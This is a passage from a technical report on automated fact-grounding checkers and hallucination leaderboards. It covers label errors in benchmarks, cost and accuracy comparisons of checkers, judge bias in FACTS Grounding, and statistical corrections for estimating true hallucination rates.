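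The same strictness lowers the engine's score on WiCE, where it falls below all six systems on the leaderboard table. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 16 supported claims that it had wrongly rejected, and Readers A and B had each accepted nine of them. AI agents read these examples and no person checked their findings, so the explanation is less certain than the scores.

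One of the engine's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. This rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Because the test set has three and a half times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, these are similar shares of each group: about 0.5% of the supported claims and about 0.4% of the unsupported ones.

ExpertQA differs in that every leading system does badly on it. The six systems in the leaderboard table score between 59.0% and 60.6%, and GauntletScore scores 60.0%, while guessing would give 50%. Models from five companies all get about the same low score, so the problem may be the labels.

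### Wrong and ambiguous labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels of 1,749 examples. Most came from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, usually 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims from each. The rest came from SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex formats). Before the check, a language model had removed claims it classified as too vague to verify, and a word-matching filter had removed near-copies of the source.

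The researchers then looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every example and wrote out their reasoning. At least one disagreed with the label on about 40% of the examples.
2. Three LLM judges rated the reasoning in those cases for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the source. The 344 examples that satisfied all three went forward.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these examples with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

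They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). The model was clearly at fault in only 68 of the 344 cases. The two readers initially agreed on 52% of the examples, and the team rechecked many of the others to correct slips.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind | Share | Source | Claim | Why it is debatable |
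|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes the career of a photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer | The source does not give his first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company deletes a tweet and explains that "it was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologises for the tweet | Readers may disagree about whether this is an apology |
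| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of the sounds of the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | Araona uses the Spanish ñ | The reader has to know that ɲ stands for that sound |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | He weighs around 198 pounds | The answer depends on whether rounding is allowed |

Most people would probably accept the last claim, and the word "around" makes it hard to fault. The Araona example depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use. The PASCAL and Rashkin standards differ on this, and a benchmark that combines eleven datasets can contain labels based on both.

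Seo and colleagues warn that the 16% rate of wrong and ambiguous examples does not apply to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced their sample. Their method also misses errors that models and annotators share, because it reviews a label only if a language model disagrees with it. The reviewers saw the model's argument before they decided, which may have persuaded them in close cases.

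Even so, the results fit the leaderboard well. The table shows the scores of the top five systems and the number of unsupported claims in the sample before and after cleaning. The count after cleaning excludes claims that the researchers relabelled as supported or removed as ambiguous.

| Dataset | Top five systems (%) | Unsupported before | Unsupported after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 59.0–60.6 | 50 | 29 |
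| AggreFact-CNN | 63.9–67.6 | 47 | 21 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 72.4–75.3 | 50 | 31 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 75.5–78.6 | 50 | 49 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.8–78.6 | 50 | 35 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 77.0–80.8 | 50 | 46 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 79.9–83.7 | 50 | 33 |
| WiCE | 82.7–87.1 | 50 | 44 |
| RAGTruth | 87.0–90.5 | 50 | 43 |
| LFQA | 87.9–89.2 | 50 | 41 |
| REVEAL | 89.0–91.6 | 50 | 42 |

The three datasets with the lowest scores lost between 38% and 55% of their unsupported claims, while the four with the highest lost 12% to 18%. This pattern is partly due to the method, since more examples were reviewed from datasets where models often disagreed with the labels. But people confirmed every change, and on AggreFact-CNN the number of supported claims rose from 47 to 62. Some of the "unsupported" claims that decision models fail to catch in that dataset are probably supported.

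Cleaning made the largest difference on ExpertQA. In Godbole and Jia's tests with the original labels, MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 60.0%. On Seo and colleagues' cleaned examples, it had a macro-F1 of 78.8%. The measures differ, and a clean-up that targets disagreements with models is bound to raise scores, so the true effect is smaller than 19 points. The gap still suggests that a better checker would score little higher on ExpertQA with its original labels.

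Wrong labels explain at most part of the remaining errors. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker should still score about 93%, well above the leaders' 79%.

### What cleaning did to the ranking

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck-7B with eight general language models, prompted without examples. They left out the four models they had used to help find the doubtful labels. MiniCheck ranked second before the labels were cleaned and fifth afterwards. These are the macro-F1 scores of the top five, in per cent. The two R1 models are open-weight models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

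| Model | All examples, original labels | All, cleaned | LLM-AggreFact part, cleaned | CoverBench, cleaned | Hover, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 76.8 |

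MiniCheck falls to fifth because of CoverBench and Hover, which are not on the leaderboard and require reasoning over tables or several articles. On the cleaned LLM-AggreFact examples alone, it is still second. Seo and colleagues, however, present the fall as evidence that bad labels distort rankings.

When scored against the original labels of the ambiguous examples, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4%, lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (13.5%) and MiniCheck (30.9%). Seo and colleagues suspect that this is because the datasets follow different conventions for unclear cases. A simpler explanation is the way the examples were selected. An example could enter this set only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were almost certain to score badly.

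Worked examples in the prompt helped eleven of the twelve general models. With nine examples, o1's score rose from 85.4% to 88.7%, the best result in the study. The examples seem to have made the models stricter. In each of the four kinds of ambiguity, GPT-4o accepted 83% to 91% of the claims without examples and 56% to 67% with them. A prompt that only defines "supported" doesn't show how strict the annotators were. The leaderboard tests systems without examples, so it may understate what a general model can do.

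Seo and colleagues also trained a checker, ClearCheck, to combine facts from several documents. To create the training examples, a language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, answered the question from another article, and repeated the process. It then wrote a claim that relied on the whole chain of facts. For unsupported examples, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail of the claim. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its macro-F1 by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, but by only 0.3 on the LLM-AggreFact part.

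All the general models in the study date from mid-2024 to early 2025, before the first decision models. Nobody has published a ranking of the current leaders on cleaned labels.

### Accuracy and cost of decision models and general models

Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with a leading general model, GPT-6 Astra, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset. Astra had to answer with a single label. They also simulated a cascade that uses Jev's answer if its probability is close enough to 0 or 1 and otherwise uses Astra's.

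| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev, then Astra when Jev is unsure | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

Astra at low effort was half a point more accurate than Jev but cost 187 times as much. The interval for that difference in accuracy is −5.6 to 4.5 points, so the sample is too small to show that the two are equally accurate. One dataset contributed only four unsupported claims, and AggreFact-CNN contributed only seven. Jev scored 48.7% on AggreFact-CNN, which implies that it caught none of those seven.

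Do Rosario and Atef stress that Jev accepts more unsupported claims, which is the larger and statistically clearer difference. Going by their published rates, Jev also accepted more of the supported claims, 82% to Astra's 73%. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, Astra would catch about nine more of them than Jev but would wrongly flag about 75 more supported claims, and it would cost almost $9 more. Which model is better depends on whether missed errors or false alarms do the user more harm.

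The cascade was about as accurate as Astra alone and cost a third as much. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so using Jev's confidence to choose them did not demonstrably help. A cascade needs probabilities that separate Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Jev's probabilities did this with an AUC of only 72.2%, compared with 86.8% for separating supported from unsupported claims. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

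In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a similar tie on whole answers. They ran five decision models and the general model gpt-6-sol on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Perplexity's Decider and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, and Jev had 82.5%.

| Judge | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
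| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

Decider took a third of a second per answer and gpt-6-sol took two seconds. Clef, second on the leaderboard, scored 68.2% on this test but 87.3% on RAGTruth in LLM-AggreFact. The leaderboard uses single claims and this test used whole answers, so a model's rank on one may not carry over to the other, even when the data comes from the same source.

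Liu and colleagues also built a cascade using only decision models, in which Decider passes its least certain answers to another decision model. It reached 84.6% on the RAGTruth answers, two points above gpt-6-sol, at about 1% to 3% of the cost. They chose the best settings on the same answers they used for testing, but choosing them on separate answers lowered the score by at most half a point. gpt-6-sol still beat the best cascade by four points on contradictions within a response and by seven on violations of a user's instructions, neither of which can be decided from the source.

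Onofri and Di Pietro's *RAIM* (2026) combines ten open-weight judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It sets each judge's weight by fitting a logistic regression to labelled examples, whereas GauntletScore fixes its weights in advance. According to Hobbs and Hinson, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a leading general model on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member, which could help a user decide when the extra judges are worth running.

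### Auditing a verdict

A decision model's probability gives an editor nothing to check. GauntletScore stores each reader's answer for each part of a claim, so an editor can find the part that failed. The editor still cannot see why a reader gave its answer, and the weights that turn the answers into a verdict are secret.

A general model can write out its reasoning, which makes some mistakes easy to spot. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a council transcript records that a "motion carries", and the model accepted the claim that the vote was unanimous. It took the lack of recorded dissent as proof, and a reader can reject that step without going through the transcript. But three LLM judges had accepted the same reasoning, so automatic review of explanations can't replace human review.

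Written reasoning did not improve ClearCheck's macro-F1, which was 83.8% with or without it. Seo and colleagues had trained the model to answer both ways, so this comparison is fairer than the one for ThinknCheck. For a model like ClearCheck, the purpose of writing out the reasoning is to let people check the verdict.

### Reading a model's hidden states

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, take the verdict from inside a language model instead of asking for it. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method has four steps:

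1. An open-weight model, the observer, reads the source, the question and the finished response once. It writes nothing.
2. The program takes the hidden states from a middle layer for the tokens of the response and averages them.
3. It puts the numbers on a common scale and reduces them to a list **x** of 512 numbers.
4. A logistic regression turns this list into a probability: P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b)), where the weights **w** and the constant b come from training.

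The observer can be a different model from the one that wrote the response, so the method also works on text from commercial models whose hidden states are not available. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the regression on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others. With four different observers, its AUC was between 87.9% and 89.4%. When they asked the same observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, the AUC was between 41.8% and 72.8%. The observers' hidden states seem to contain information that is missing from their answers. However, the researchers tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

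The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck reached 66.3% on these responses. That comparison favours the probe, which had trained on RAGTruth and could learn its annotators' labelling habits. LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported words, had trained on the same data and reached 86.4%, three points below the best probe. Combining LettuceDetect and the probe by averaging their scores gave 92.4%, so the two make partly different mistakes.

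The probe takes 60 to 200 milliseconds per response, fast enough to run before a user sees an answer. It is weakest on summaries, with an AUC of 77% to 84% on RAGTruth and 64% to 70% on another collection, HaluEval. Anyone who changes the observer has to train a new probe. The probe gives only one probability for a whole response, so an editor still has to find the unsupported sentence.

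## Vectara and FACTS Grounding: hallucination rates measured by a checker

A hallucination rate is the share of a language model's texts that contain something the source does not support. Two widely quoted leaderboards publish this rate or its opposite, the share of texts that are grounded. One comes from Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. The other, FACTS Grounding, comes from Google. A checker judges the texts on both leaderboards, so the published figures depend on the checker's mistakes as well as the model's.

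### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara measures a model's rate in three steps:

1. The model receives a set of articles and has to summarise each one. The prompt tells it to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything, and to write at most 20% of the original length.
2. A checker called HHEM compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
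3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

A model that cannot summarise a passage may refuse with a fixed sentence. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles summarised as a separate "answer rate". A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hard articles. For example, if a model summarises 1,000 articles and gets 100 wrong, its rate is 10%. If it had refused 50 of them, including 40 that it got wrong, its rate would be 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Its answer rate would be 95%, just high enough to appear in the chart of leading models in Vectara's announcement.

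HHEM is a trained classifier, like AlignScore and MiniCheck. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Vectara staff, describes an open version with 110 million parameters. Its training data included RAGTruth, but Vectara keeps the other details confidential.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced its test articles because the leading models' scores had become too similar to separate. The old set had about 1,000 articles, mainly from news sites and Wikipedia, with a median length of 217 words. The new one has over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from ten fields including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as high complexity, such as a manual explaining how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its boot order. The articles are private, which makes it harder to train a model on them but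 prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

Rates rose sharply with the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara expected the rise because the new articles are harder. However, it also changed the prompt, and the leaderboard now uses the commercial version of HHEM. Tamber and colleagues report that the old leaderboard used the open version. Rates from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

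Vectara also found higher hallucination rates for longer and more complex articles. Models probably do make more mistakes on these, but so do checkers. The checkers in *TRUE* did worse on sources of more than 200 tokens, so it is unclear from the rates alone how much of the increase comes from false alarms.

The most recent figures come from Hobbs and Hinson, who read Vectara's table of 22 October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may add more unsupported material, or they may reword the article more and so trigger more false alarms from the checker.

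Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers, because high rates for well-known models help it sell access to HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both. Vectara runs the checker on every query its customers send, according to its *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM*. This interest doesn't make the rates wrong, but it is a reason to want independent measurements of the commercial checker's accuracy, which the announcement doesn't include.

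### FaithBench: summaries on which checkers disagree

FaithBench tests checkers on hard cases from Vectara's old leaderboard. It has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Its developers chose the articles on which five checkers, including HHEM, disagreed most often. Annotators then marked unsupported material as unwanted, benign (true but not in the article) or questionable.

Tamber and colleagues tested checkers on three easier datasets and on the 599 summaries that most annotators considered either consistent or to contain unwanted material. The table shows balanced accuracy when each checker judged a whole summary at once. The prompt for GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, came from Google's leaderboard.

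| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

HHEM does little better than guessing on FaithBench. This score understates its ability, because its disagreements with other checkers helped to select the articles. But MiniCheck-7B was not used in the selection and scored only three points higher. Splitting the summaries into claims raised HHEM's score to 66.7% and MiniCheck-7B's to 60.1%.

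Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge the human annotations of other summaries of the same article. With nine annotated summaries in the prompt, o3-mini reached 84.0%. It caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted material and accepted 87% of the consistent ones.

FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more like the annotators did than Vectara's leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the human labels, while the leaderboard reversed 16. Part of that difference is expected, because FaithJudge was given labels for the same articles that the annotators' ranking was based on. The method needs such labels for every article, so Vectara could not apply it to 7,700 new articles without much more annotation.

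### FACTS Grounding: several judges and an eligibility check

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) tests longer and more varied answers than Vectara's summaries. Each of its 1,719 examples has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The requests include question answering, summarizing and rewriting. Google DeepMind published 860 examples and withheld 859 so that developers could not tune their models to the private ones. A model's score is its average over both sets.

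Several LLM judges mark each response as grounded or not, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The judges also decide whether the response does what the user asked. A response that doesn't is "ineligible" and counts as a failure even if every word is grounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" follows from the document but is useless. Without the eligibility check, a model could win by writing such answers. Vectara's leaderboard has no such check, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations there by copying the article.

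Version 1 of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, because a model may score responses from its own family higher. The final score is the mean of the judges' scores. At the launch in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score, 83.6%.

Version 2, from December 2025, uses the same examples but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 rated grounded and 68 rated not grounded. The table covers the judges from both versions, each using the prompt from its own version. The second and third columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

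| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses caught | All responses judged grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 98.8% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 88.5% | 29.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 78.6% | 27.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 83.3% | 48.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Human raters | | | 78.8% |

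The old judges missed most of the ungrounded responses. The new ones caught more of them but also rejected more of the grounded ones. Because there were only 68 ungrounded responses, the detection rates are uncertain by about 12 points either way.

On average, the old judges rated 85.9% of these responses as grounded and the new judges 70.3%, so changing the judges lowered the score of identical texts by almost 16 points. The human figure lies between the two. Published scores fell by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a third-party list that apparently uses version 1 scores, shows a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%.

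These are some of the version 2 scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025. Most have a 95% interval of about two points either way.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The top four models come from the two companies whose models act as judges, and version 2 no longer has a judge from Anthropic. Judges' bias towards models from their own company may have raised these four scores, but it cannot explain the whole order, since three other OpenAI models are at the bottom of this table.

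Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on 25.8% of the FACTS examples but on only 7.0% of Vectara's articles. The two leaderboards differ in their documents, checkers, eligibility rules and the length of the generated texts. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a five-sentence summary is fully grounded 90% of the time and a 20-sentence answer only 67%.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

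If the checker's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the true rate. Let *p* be the share of texts that are really unsupported and *f* the share that the checker flags. TPR and TNR are its true-positive and true-negative rates. The flagged texts are the supported ones that it wrongly rejects and the unsupported ones that it catches:

f = (1 − p)(1 − TPR) + p × TNR.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives f = (1 − TPR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1), and therefore

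p = (f − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Hobbs and Hinson's Reader A has a TPR of 92.7% on RAGTruth (the share of supported text it passes) and a TNR of 78.9% (the share of unsupported text it flags). If a checker with these rates grades 1,000 claims from a system whose true error rate is 5%, it wrongly flags about 69 of the 950 supported claims and catches about 39 of the 50 unsupported ones. The flagged rate is 10.9%, more than twice the true rate, and only 36% of the flags are right. Putting 10.9% into the formula gives (0.109 − 0.073) / 0.716, which is 5%.

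Now suppose that another system makes exactly as many errors but paraphrases more, and that the checker accepts only 85% of the system's supported claims. The checker would then flag 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.789, or 18.2%, of its claims. The system would look much worse than the first on a leaderboard, although the two are equally reliable. Correcting its rate with the first system's TPR would still give 15.2%, three times the true rate of 5%. Godbole and Jia found misestimates of this kind in tests on real systems.

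### When the correction fails

The formula works only if TPR and TNR are accurate for the texts being checked, and both can vary greatly between kinds of text. The table applies the formula to the same flagged rate of 10.9%, using the TPR and TNR that Hobbs and Hinson measured for Reader A on three datasets.

| Rates taken from | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
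| RAGTruth | 92.7% | 78.9% | 0.716 | 5.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.4% | 36.8% | 0.342 | 24.2% |
| WiCE | 88.3% | 83.4% | 0.717 | −1.1% |

A negative rate is impossible, so a user who gets one can tell that the borrowed rates do not fit, but the user cannot tell this from the 24.2%.

The correction also fails when the checker is weak. It divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This divisor approaches zero as the checker approaches guessing, so the division magnifies errors. HHEM-2.1-Open has a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries, which makes the divisor 0.288. If the checker made mistakes at the same rates on two models whose true hallucination rates were ten points apart, their flagged rates would differ by only 2.9 points. With its balanced accuracy of 52.6% on FaithBench, they would differ by half a point.

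The FACTS scores show both problems. On the 320 human-rated responses, the two new judges accepted an average of 78.0% of the grounded responses and 41.9% of the ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, a model that never made a mistake would score about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to that maximum. A model that never wrote a grounded response would still score about 42% if its responses were eligible. o3 and o4-mini score well below 42%, so either many of their responses were ineligible or the judges were stricter with them than with the 320 human-rated responses.

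### The human labels a user needs

To find a system's true error rate, a user needs human labels for that system's own output, on the kind of text it will handle in practice. When errors are rare, the TPR matters most. In the example with a true rate of 5%, a one-point error in the TPR shifts the estimate by 1.3 points, while a one-point error in the TNR shifts it by less than 0.1 points.

The correction therefore needs many labelled claims. With 100 labelled supported claims, the TPR has a 95% margin of about five points, which puts the estimate of *p* off by up to seven points, more than the 5% being estimated. With 1,000, the margin on *p* is still about two points. A user could get the same precision by labelling about 400 claims chosen at random and counting the unsupported ones.

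The checker is more useful for deciding which claims to label. The user runs it on a large amount of output, then has people label a random sample of the claims it flagged and another of those it accepted. If *a* is the share of flagged claims that people find unsupported and *b* the share of accepted claims that they find unsupported, then

p = f × a + (1 − f) × b.

In the example, *a* is 36% and *b* is 1.2%. Labelling 200 claims from each group gives a margin of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for 400 claims chosen at random. This method doesn't use error rates from another dataset, so it works even if the checker is biased against paraphrase. To compare two systems, the user needs a labelled sample like this from each.

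These margins assume that the claims are independent and the labels are right. Claims from the same answer are often wrong together, so it is better to take one claim from each of many answers than many from a few. If annotators wrongly reject 2% of the supported claims, a true rate of 5% will look like almost 7%, however many claims they label.
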